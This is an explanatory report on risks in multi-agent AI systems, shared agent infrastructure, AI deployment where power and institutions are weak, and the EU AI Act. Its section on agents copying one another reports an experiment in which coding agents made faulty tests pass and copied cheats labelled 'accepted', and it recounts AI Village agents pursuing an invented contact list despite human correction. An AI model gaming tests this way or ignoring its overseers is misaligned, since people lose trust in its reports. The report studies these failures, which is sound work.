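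*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) argues that when agents with different owners interact, failures can arise that no single owner's controls can address. Even if every agent passes its tests and follows its instructions, the exchange between them can still go wrong, and each owner can inspect and change only its own side of that exchange.

The framework is ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, and found that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose, even internally. Where firms have automated negotiation, the other side is often still a person. For example, agents from the software company Pactum negotiate with human suppliers on Walmart's behalf. A firm can enter a multi-agent system without choosing to. If a customer sends an agent to a help desk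 built for people, the help desk's agent has to deal with an agent that nobody tested it with.

### Three settings and four kinds of failure

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the interacting agents have in common:

| Setting | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | It knows where each agent came from | That organisation |
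| Federated governance | Several organisations, under agreed rules | The shared rules and whoever runs them | Each organisation for its own agents; the shared framework for what passes between them |
| Open environment | Nobody governs the whole | Verification, or none | Each organisation for its own agents; standards bodies and providers of public infrastructure for the rest |

An internal team of coding agents belongs in the first row, an online marketplace with rules for sellers' agents in the second, and the open internet in the third. The risks in each row also apply to the next, and a single organisation controls less of the system with each row.

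The failures between agents fall into four groups. In miscoordination, cooperating agents misunderstand one another. In contagion, an error, a secret or a hostile instruction spreads from agent to agent. Strategic failures occur when agents serve owners with conflicting interests. In the last group, many agents together overload or distort something they all use, such as a market or a reputation system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the report, acknowledges that none of these failures is entirely new. Agents make them faster and more widespread, and leave people less time to step in.

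The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a chat, provides an example of contagion. In 2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file named after the list, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents ran on models from different companies, so using a variety of models did not by itself stop the error from spreading.

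The best real-world evidence of strategic failure comes from simpler software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing algorithms, even though the algorithms had no direct way to communicate. This failure benefits the software's owners at their customers' expense, so they have little reason to look for it, although they are best placed to detect it. The framework therefore recommends that a marketplace make monitoring a condition of taking part.

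For each failure, Reid and colleagues list the conditions that make it likely, some controls that prevent it or limit the damage, and who can apply them. They do the same for tracing who caused an outcome, authorising actions, overseeing them and evaluating the system.

### One wrong quantity and three firms

In a hypothetical purchase, a clinic's agent uses an online marketplace to order 40 printer cartridges at $50 each, expecting to pay $2,000. The supplier's agent counts in cases of ten, so it reads the order as 400 cartridges and asks the clinic's bank for $20,000. The bank's agent checks that the clinic has authorised payments of up to $25,000 to this supplier, and pays. The supplier ships the goods. All three agents have followed their instructions, and all three firms' logs show an ordinary transaction.

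This is federated governance because the marketplace has rules for its members. The trouble started with a condition Reid and colleagues call semantic divergence, in which the two sides use the same term with different meanings. Two other conditions made it worse: neither firm can see inside the other's agent, and neither can reverse a payment or a shipment alone. The misunderstanding between the two agents therefore led to a payment that nobody at the clinic had intended.

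| Stage | What goes wrong | Control | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | "Quantity" means cartridges to one agent and cases to the other | Common definitions of units and terms | The marketplace and its members |
| Confirmation | Neither agent notices the difference | Both agents restate the terms before the order becomes binding | The marketplace |
| Payment | The bank's agent checks only the spending limit | A person approves large payments | The clinic, through its instructions to the bank |
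| Settlement | Money and goods move before anyone looks | A waiting period before the deal is final | The marketplace and the bank |
| Investigation | Each log covers one part of the story | Shared identities, and records that each firm signs and others can join up | All three firms, under common rules |
| Remedy | Each owner insists that its agent acted correctly | A clause that settles whose reading counts | The marketplace agreement |

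A standard message format would not have caught the error, because 40 is a valid quantity. Reid and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Restating the terms would not have helped if both agents had only repeated "40", but it would have revealed the error if they had also stated the total price, since $2,000 and $20,000 do not match.

The clinic could have prevented the loss by itself by requiring a person to approve every payment above, say, $5,000. The claim that no single owner's controls can address such failures is therefore too strong for this case. But the clinic cannot alone correct the supplier's reading, recall the goods or prove where the error began. Human approval also slows every large purchase, including the correct ones.

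In a similar example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The error is entirely the buyer's, and the agent could have avoided it by checking the limit again just before committing. But once the seller has accepted, the buyer depends on the marketplace's dispute process.

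If one company owned all three agents, it could apply every control in the table. On the open internet, with no marketplace, nobody could apply most of them, though the clinic could still require approval, set a lower limit or refuse to deal with unknown agents. Separate contracts are a poor substitute for common rules when many firms trade with one another. Fifty firms would need 1,225 contracts to cover every pair (50 × 49 / 2), but they could all sign one common agreement instead. A mistake in that agreement would affect all fifty, so it is a possible common-cause failure.

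The framework is more useful for locating responsibility than for setting priorities. Reid and colleagues do not prescribe controls, because the right choice depends on the stakes and the cost. They also assume that the people behind the agents follow the agreed rules, so a marketplace would have to plan separately for suppliers that deliberately exploit the ambiguity.

### Agents that copy one another

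The quantity error spread because each agent relied on the message before it. Agents can also pick up one another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, registered the methods and predictions before running each experiment.

The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. They were instructed not to tailor code to the test and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

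When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of everyone's code. A program labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and team members had no example to copy, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this largely to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

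Other experiments kept the cheat the same but changed the information about it in the record. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had since overturned the approval. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. Rejecting a cheat removes the sign that it is permitted, but other agents can still learn a working method from the record.

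Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Where they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the ones between labels, because after the first round most of the cheating neighbours had chosen to cheat rather than been assigned to by Vaid.

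The timing of a warning also mattered. In teams, after an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already recorded as accepted. An organisation that lets agents report problems therefore has to act on reports before its automatic checks approve the work.

The other agents and the shared record formed part of each agent's environment and changed its behaviour without any change to the model. The size of the effect depended on the model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Since the tasks stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that technical robustness and environmental context interact. It also counts against the weakest-link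 reading, because the most robust model behaved well even where cheating had been accepted.

About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline figures mostly reflect that model's behaviour. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating did not spread on every task.

### From code to commerce

Vaid's results give a buyer good reason not to rely on tests that run a supplier's agent alone. They are much weaker evidence of how often misconduct would spread between trading firms. The agents in a team had the same instructions and task and could read one another's code, whereas firms give their agents different instructions and seldom show competitors how those agents work. A rival's agent would see prices, offers and reputation scores, which reveal less about method. The experiments also involved no contracts, customers or money, any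 of which could make owners watch more closely or give agents more to gain from cheating.

The nearest commercial equivalent is a codebase that accepts contributions from several firms' agents if they pass automatic tests. A marketplace might produce a similar effect if its records showed that a forbidden tactic had led to a completed sale, but nobody has demonstrated this. In a closer test, each agent would have a different owner, budget and set of instructions, and would see only the others' offers and results. Researchers would then measure whether forbidden tactics spread. In the July 2026 intrusion, agents adopted one another's goals outside a planned experiment on contagion, but all of them belonged to OpenAI.

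### Infrastructure between the agents

Several of the controls in the cartridge example need systems that no trading firm owns. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call these "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols that are outside the agents and shape how agents affect their surroundings. They compare training a model to training a driver, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

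The first function is to attribute actions. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. An agent ID distinguishes one running copy of an agent from another and can carry certificates about, for example, which tools the agent can use. In the cartridge case, the binding and the ID would establish which copy of the clinic's agent placed the order and on whose behalf. The law would still have to determine who must bear the loss.

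Certificates and IDs can create false confidence. Chan and colleagues cite 2009 research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Thieves can also use a genuine ID. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) cites a count of 24 million leaked machine credentials on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, and 70% of those from 2022 still worked.

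The second function is to shape interactions. A website could give agents a separate channel and close it during an attack while people continue to use the site. Oversight layers let someone stop or correct an action, and common protocols let agents exchange messages. Commitment devices bind the parties to a deal. For example, an escrow service could hold the clinic's money until both agents confirm the number of cartridges and the total price.

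The third function is to detect and remedy harm, through incident reports and rollbacks. Rollbacks can reverse a bank payment but not an injury caused by a robot, and easy reversals may make owners careless. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, so that users pay a premium or part of each loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* rates infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature than the protocols that let agents work together.

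### Who would build it and who would pay

A single firm can benefit from an oversight layer or a rollback tool, but an agent ID is useful only if other firms recognise it, so somebody has to persuade many firms to adopt the same system. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private companies to build most of the necessary infrastructure. Developers attract more users if people can limit an agent's spending or undo its mistakes, and websites want to admit useful agents while blocking malicious ones. These companies would pay for the systems and presumably recover the cost from their customers.

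Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, already lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. Some other useful tools would be harder to sell. Merchants may resist rollbacks, for example, because reversed orders make demand difficult to predict. Chan and colleagues note that US law already gives cardholders a right to dispute fraudulent charges, and that governments could intervene similarly for agents.

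Companies have the least commercial reason to protect against failures across the whole economy, because customers rarely choose an agent for how little it adds to the risk of a market crash. Chan therefore sees a stronger case for public involvement in monitoring across companies and in "circuit breakers" that restrict agents during an emergency. The US financial regulator standardised circuit breakers for stock exchanges only after the crash of 1987. For now, Chan recommends that governments watch for problems and let agents' users prove their official identity, but hold off on larger interventions.

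Reid and colleagues are less confident about the open internet. A company can issue identities to its own agents but has no commercial reason to issue them to everyone else's, and no widely trusted body does so. They suggest that a standards body with government funding could issue them, on the model of Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, but none has taken this on. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* reports that the US standards agency NIST proposed a demonstration project on agent identity in February 2026, but this is still a long way from a working public service.

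The two views are compatible. Companies will probably pay for tools that their customers notice, so shared identity, monitoring and emergency controls would have to be publicly funded or required by law.

### Privacy and power

A system that can trace every agent to its owner can also track people. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, notes that a record of who delegated what to which agent may also reveal a company's structure and working methods.

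One reply is that an agent can be traceable without being publicly named. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and release it only under set conditions, much as internet providers give customers' details to criminal investigators. Alternatively, an agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it, or that its owner has enough money for a purchase, without revealing a name or bank balance. These methods reduce what trading partners learn, but an intermediary's database would still be a target for thieves and governments.

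*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a national identity layer for agents in China that divides the information linking an agent to a person, so that no one party holds all of it. It would build on the Ministry of Public Security's online identity service. The authorities could still compel disclosure, but doing so would leave a record for auditors. This record would protect people only if the auditors were independent of the authorities and could act on what they found.

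The other main objection is that whoever runs the infrastructure gains power over everyone who depends on it. A company that issues IDs could refuse to recognise its competitors' IDs or give its own agents faster access. Firms would find it hard to leave, because they would lose contact with everyone who stayed. Handing the system to a government would avoid the commercial conflict of interest but raise fears of surveillance and censorship.

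Chan replies that there is no evidence yet of favouritism or lock-in among agent systems, and that regulators can watch for both. Open standards from bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force would let several providers compete. Governments could also require different systems to work together, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does for some messaging services. Waiting for evidence is risky, though, because a dominant system may be hard to displace by then.

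The internet's routing system shows how long a weakness can last. Its main protocol lets any network claim to offer a route to any other. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider that meant to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that networks have still been slow to adopt a version that can verify such claims. Reid and colleagues conclude that shared safeguards for agents will be cheaper to build now than to add later. The routing example supports their conclusion, but it is also a reason to make early systems easy to replace, since everybody may otherwise have to keep using the first design.

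## Deployment where electricity, connectivity or institutions are weak

The systems that would let different firms' agents recognise and restrain one another are unfinished everywhere. In many places an agent would also have to operate without steady power, a dependable network, or a regulator with enough staff to act on a complaint. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that safety rules assume all three, so a system that experts judge safe in one country can be unsafe in another. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

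Orembo separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses the system, and include exclusion, surveillance, failures in neglected languages and decisions that nobody can challenge. Orembo thinks international safety work concentrates on model risks and so overlooks much of the harm that Africans already face. A UN scientific panel gives the example of machine translation that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

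According to Orembo, safety proposals assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and connectivity, formal labour markets that leave records, and a press and civil society able to expose failures. Under these conditions a transparency report is a reasonable safeguard, because a journalist, regulator or judge can make the company answer for what the report reveals, but it may change nothing where these conditions are missing.

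Suppose an AI agent that administers welfare wrongly stops payments to 100 households in each of two countries. In the first, a tribunal restores the payments after a month, so the households lose 100 monthly payments in total. In the second, the households cannot appeal, and they lose 1,200 payments over a year. The agent makes the same number of errors in both countries, but the lack of an appeal makes the loss twelve times as large.

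Strong institutions do not guarantee a quick remedy, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed. Orembo is making a comparison, not claiming that richer countries' institutions are perfect. Testing that comparison requires evidence about local conditions and how real systems perform in them.

### Risk lists from Africa and India

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety very broadly, to include election deepfakes, job losses and electronic waste. Two of its points directly concern the conditions in which an agent operates. Unreliable electricity could often take a diagnostic tool offline at a critical moment, and many African states struggle to enforce their data protection laws. The paper cites a 2018 article on medical AI in rural areas for the point about electricity, so that point is a reasonable expectation more than a finding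 about current systems.

They propose five measures:

- policy that puts first the rights of the people most exposed to harm
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly safety forum under the African Union

Orembo also favours a regional institute, since few of Africa's 54 countries could build a sophisticated testing body alone.

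*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the risks of AI in India's public digital services, beginning with education and lending. Some of its 37 classes of risk concern infrastructure. For instance, government video lessons keep buffering during class on slow rural connections, and a learning app needs a newer version of Android than the state's tablets can run.

One system takes school attendance by face recognition and stores the data locally. During an outage it cannot send the data, and the national schools database marks the school as "closed" until the connection returns. This error can occur even when the face recognition works perfectly, because the database treats missing data as evidence that nobody came. An agent that used the database to allocate school meals could cut off supplies to a full school.

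Aggarwal and colleagues propose that a problem is an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably remove it. Buffering qualifies because a new version could download a lesson overnight. The test is harder to apply to power cuts that stop a classroom smart board, which they also list, because no software can keep the board running. Their catalogue mixes reported events with what read like invented scenarios, and field research is still to come. It is a good guide to what an investigator should look for in India, but it cannot show how often each failure happens.

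### Figures on power and law

Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and that the region's countries averaged 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. Fewer than 13% of people used the internet in South Sudan, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The available figures are dated, and conditions may have improved since. Regional averages also combine city hospitals with generators and villages with no grid.

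The figures on law are more recent and come from *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which assesses 135 countries and jurisdictions on evidence up to September 2025. It divides them into a Global North of developed economies and a Global South of developing ones. It defines a case as one country's framework covering one policy area, such as children's rights.

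| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 55 | 27 |
| Average number of policy areas covered | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Share of cases that are non-binding | 42% | 78% |

Coverage in the Global South has grown quickly, from an average of 2.5 areas in the previous edition, but mostly through voluntary guidance. Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were implementing their frameworks in 45% of cases there, compared with 55% worldwide. Only 28 of the 135 countries have an independent oversight body.

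These numbers support Orembo's description of the surroundings, though they measure what governments do, not how much harm people suffer. A country can ignore a binding rule or follow a voluntary one. Some of the gaps are also common in rich countries. Only 18% of all the countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, and without disclosure even strong courts and newspapers have little information to act on.

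Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. That figure comes from the first edition of the same index, and several people worked on both publications, so it is not independent confirmation.

### When an approval does not arrive

Connectivity can change the effect of a safeguard. In a hypothetical rural health service, an agent takes 200 actions a day, each of which needs approval from a district office. If the connection to the office works 99.9% of the time, one request fails every five days on average. If it works 90% of the time, 20 fail each day.

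The service must decide what the agent does when the reviewer doesn't answer a request. Suppose the reviewer would have refused 5% of these requests, correctly in each case.

| Link works | Failed requests a day | Wrong actions a day if the agent proceeds | Sound actions held up a day if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 20 | 1 | 19 |

An agent that proceeds takes a wrong action about once every 100 days with the better link and every day with the worse one. An agent that stops avoids those mistakes, but with the worse link it also delays 19 sound actions a day.

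The safer setting depends on the task. Let r be the share of requests that the reviewer would refuse, W the harm from a wrong action and D the harm from delaying a sound one. For each failed request, proceeding causes expected harm of rW, and stopping causes (1 − r)D. Proceeding is safer if

rW < (1 − r)D

With r at 5%, W must be less than 19 times D for the agent to proceed. If the agent is changing a patient's dose, it should stop, because a mistake could kill and most patients can wait an hour for a correct change. If it is sending an ambulance, it should usually proceed, because a delay could kill, while a needless trip wastes fuel and briefly ties up the vehicle. A single setting for the whole agent would be wrong for one of these tasks.

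Singapore's guidance recommends refusing an action whenever no approver is available. If the connection works 99.9% of the time, the health service would have one action delayed about every five days. If it works 90% of the time, staff would have an action blocked about 20 times a day, and some might switch off the approval step to get their work done. The rule would then protect patients less than a more flexible one that staff were willing to keep.

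Averages also don't show how long each failure lasts. A link that works 90% of the time could drop repeatedly for a few seconds, in which case the agent can retry. It could also fail for 2.4 hours every day, which makes D much larger for urgent work and leaves the reviewer with a queue when the connection returns. Long tasks are also more likely to be interrupted. If a task needs ten successive approvals and failures are independent, it has a 35% chance of finishing without interruption on the worse link (0.9¹⁰) and a 99% chance on the better one.

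The service could depend less on the link by letting a nurse at the clinic approve routine actions within fixed limits. This organisational change makes up for weak infrastructure only if the nurse has the training and the time.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

The field studies from Thailand and Kenya concern decision aids, which give advice and leave the decision to a person. The studies can show how surroundings affect the quality and use of AI advice, but they are only indirect evidence about agents, which act by themselves.

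The Thai study dates from 2020, and the technology has changed since. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. There were about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and results could take ten weeks. Google had built a system that could identify the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result within ten minutes.

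Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system to read medical scans. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. But the nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. If the system read 90% of the accepted images correctly, at most about 72 of every 100 images taken received a correct result the same day (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72).

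The software also had to upload each image to the cloud. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic screened only ten in the first two hours.

Rejecting a poor image is much like an agent stopping when an approval doesn't arrive. Rejecting images protected the system's accuracy, but the clinic told each affected patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses thought some of these visits were unnecessary because the rejected scans looked healthy to them. A test that measured only accuracy on accepted images would have missed these problems.

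The system was still useful when conditions allowed. The researchers described one nurse, who had previously screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with it. This counts against the weakest-link version of the socio-technical argument, which holds that a good model adds nothing until the lighting and the network are fixed.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study in Thailand's national screening programme, confirmed that the model performed well. When it flagged disease, it was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for retinal specialists. But it rejected between 8% and 39% of images, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. If that range reflects differences between clinics using the same model, patients at the clinic with the highest rejection rate were almost five times as likely to leave without an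 answer as patients at the clinic with the lowest.

### A second check in Kenyan clinics

Kenya has a similar shortage of doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship, provide much of the care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers a tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

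AI Consult reads the officer's notes at set points in a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal, but they must open and acknowledge a red one before they continue. They still make the final decision. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent a seriously ill child home.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its officers the tool. Independent physicians, who did not know which officers had it, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits.

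For the first month, Penda trained the officers but did little else to encourage use. Officers with the tool left the final signal red almost as often as colleagues for whom the software ran silently in the background. Observers in the clinics found that responses had slowed because so many officers were using the system at once. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. The team also adjusted the model's instructions so that it would not recommend tests the clinics could not perform.

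From March, Penda added active support. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers showed officers how their record of resolving red signals compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool but stayed at about 40% among the rest.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction with active support |
|---|---|---|
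| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests and investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Each figure compares officers who had the tool with those who did not. The reduction in treatment errors roughly tripled with the same underlying model, which suggests that the organisation around a model can matter as much as the model. But the table does not isolate the effect of the coaching, because engineers had also made the software faster and the officers had a month's practice with it. The uncertainty ranges for treatment errors overlap (−3.0% to 11.1% in the first month and 6.8% to 18.3% afterwards), and the effect on investigations shrank slightly. To separate the effect of coaching from that of better software, Penda would have had to give everyone in the group the improved tool and coach only half of them.

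Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is awkward to act on once the clinical officer has already explained the treatment to the patient. A slower model with better medical reasoning could have helped less in these clinics. This fits the view that technical design and local context interact, since the value of a technical improvement depends on the network and the pace of the clinic.

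Penda, however, is not a typical low-resource provider. It has kept electronic records in the cloud since 2017, and an earlier set of automatic reminders, along with other improvements, had already raised its compliance with treatment guidelines from 40% to more than 90%. The results show what a well-organised provider can achieve in a country short of doctors, but they are little evidence of what would happen in a clinic that loses power every week.

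### Harmful advice and patients' health

Physicians judged errors in that study from written notes, and two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the work, and employees of OpenAI and Penda carried it out. A separate trial then looked at patients, enrolling 9,691 at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. It again compared officers with and without the tool.

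Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better notes and decisions but no significant change in short-term outcomes.

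The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit because failures were so rare. If the tool cut failures by 13%, the same proportion as for treatment errors, researchers would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. The trial had fewer than 5,000 in each. It found no sign that the tool had harmed patients, but rare harms would be just as hard to detect.

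*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examines an earlier version of the tool, using 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in mid-2024. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but physicians judged that 115 visits (7.8%) included a harmful recommendation, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that the most common problem was unsuitable medication, and that follow-up found no patient who had suffered as a result. The tool also removed a risk from the officer's original notes in 118 visits. This is slightly more than the number of visits with a harmful recommendation, but the comparison does not account for how serious each case was.

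Penda's staff had audited 100 cases from the early version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess. If harmful advice occurred in 7.8% of visits, the probability of finding none in 99 cases would be about 1 in 3,000 (0.922⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Either the tool changed between the two reviews or the reviewers judged harm differently. This supports Orembo's call for local testing, but the testers should also be independent of the provider.

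An agent that ordered medicine by itself would remove the officer's chance to reject bad advice. Officers did not reject it reliably, but they kept 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations out of the notes.

### Are these problems of AI or of development?

Poor lighting and slow networks make medicine harder with or without AI. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme writes in a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues that "implementation gaps, in many contexts, are development gaps." On this view, a government would do better to spend money on electricity, courts and doctors than on AI safety.

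The Thai case partly supports this. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the later screening work, points out that specialist treatment may be unavailable even if AI finds more disease. A health ministry might also gain more from lamps and a backup internet connection than from a slightly more accurate model.

But the test in ASTRA identifies the problems that builders could have avoided. A version that analysed images on the clinic's own computer would not need to upload them, and a version that coped with dim photographs would reject fewer. The light was already bad before the AI was introduced, but the new quality threshold meant that a patient whose photograph was too dim had to make an extra journey. Setting such a threshold, or deciding what an agent does when its connection fails, is an AI safety decision, even if poverty is the reason it matters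 so much.

Vilas Dhar, who wrote the index's other foreword and heads a foundation that funds work on AI, disputes the development explanation for a different reason. Dhar thinks many governments in the Global South have the skill to write binding rules but lack bargaining power, because they depend on foreign technology they cannot yet replace. More electricity would not fix that, but a regional institute might help if builders wanted its approval to sell to many countries at once.

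### The cost of waiting for local rules

Extra safety rules could also deprive people of a useful service. Where the alternative to AI is an overworked clinical officer with nobody senior to ask, delaying the tool is itself a risk. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in about 29,000. If that is right, a six-month delay for paperwork would result in preventable diagnostic errors in roughly 11,000 visits and preventable treatment errors in roughly 14,500.

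Aggarwal and colleagues count a missed public benefit as a risk, and they warn that expensive, specialised audits could stifle the start-ups and public agencies that provide useful services. A multinational company might easily afford to comply with a rule that would be prohibitively expensive for a local one.

The estimate for Penda is probably at the upper end of the harm a delay would cause, because the trial did not establish that fewer recorded errors made patients healthier. The earlier version also gave harmful advice, which is another reason to check before expanding. Local oversight did not prevent the research. Kenya's health ministry, its digital health agency, Nairobi County and an ethics committee all approved Penda's study.

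A proportionate rule could build on the silent running that Penda used for its comparison group. For a few weeks, the software would process real local cases without showing its advice to anyone, and independent clinicians would review a sample. If harmful advice occurred in 7.8% of cases, a sample of 37 would have a 95% chance of including at least one example. A fault that affected one case in 1,000 would require about 3,000 cases for the same chance, so a shared institute would help most with rare faults. Kenya and Tanzania, for instance, could pool their tests of a medical system that works in Swahili.

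Testers running an agent silently would record the actions it proposed without carrying them out. This would reveal many bad first steps, but not how the agent behaves once its own earlier actions have changed the records, or what it does when the power fails halfway through a task. Testers would have to cut the connection during a trial with dummy patients and see whether the agent stops, proceeds or records something false.

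## How European Union law applies to agents

Local testing depends largely on the goodwill of the system's supplier unless a law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight for some uses of AI. But in July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Risk classes and roles

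The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by purpose. Article 5 bans a few practices outright, such as harmful manipulation. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems if they meet strict requirements. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for listed uses in eight sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and border control. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The Act places few requirements on most other systems. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models that most agents run on, with extra duties for the most capable models.

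Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, so the term roughly matches "builder". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. Three articles divide the main duties for high-risk systems:

- **Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely.
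- **Article 26** requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, give oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend it if it poses a risk.
- **Article 25** turns a deployer into a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

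The AI Act does not mention agents as a separate category. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the existing definitions of systems and models cover them, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act does not oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. This seems too pessimistic, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. The Act's more serious weakness is that a deployer can appoint a trained overseer who still misses most of the agent's mistakes, as people often do.

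### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | Apply; since 2 December they also cover AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| General-purpose models | Apply |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Apply in a weaker form: organisations must support it but no longer have to ensure it |
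| Transparency towards people who deal with AI | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in the eight areas | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
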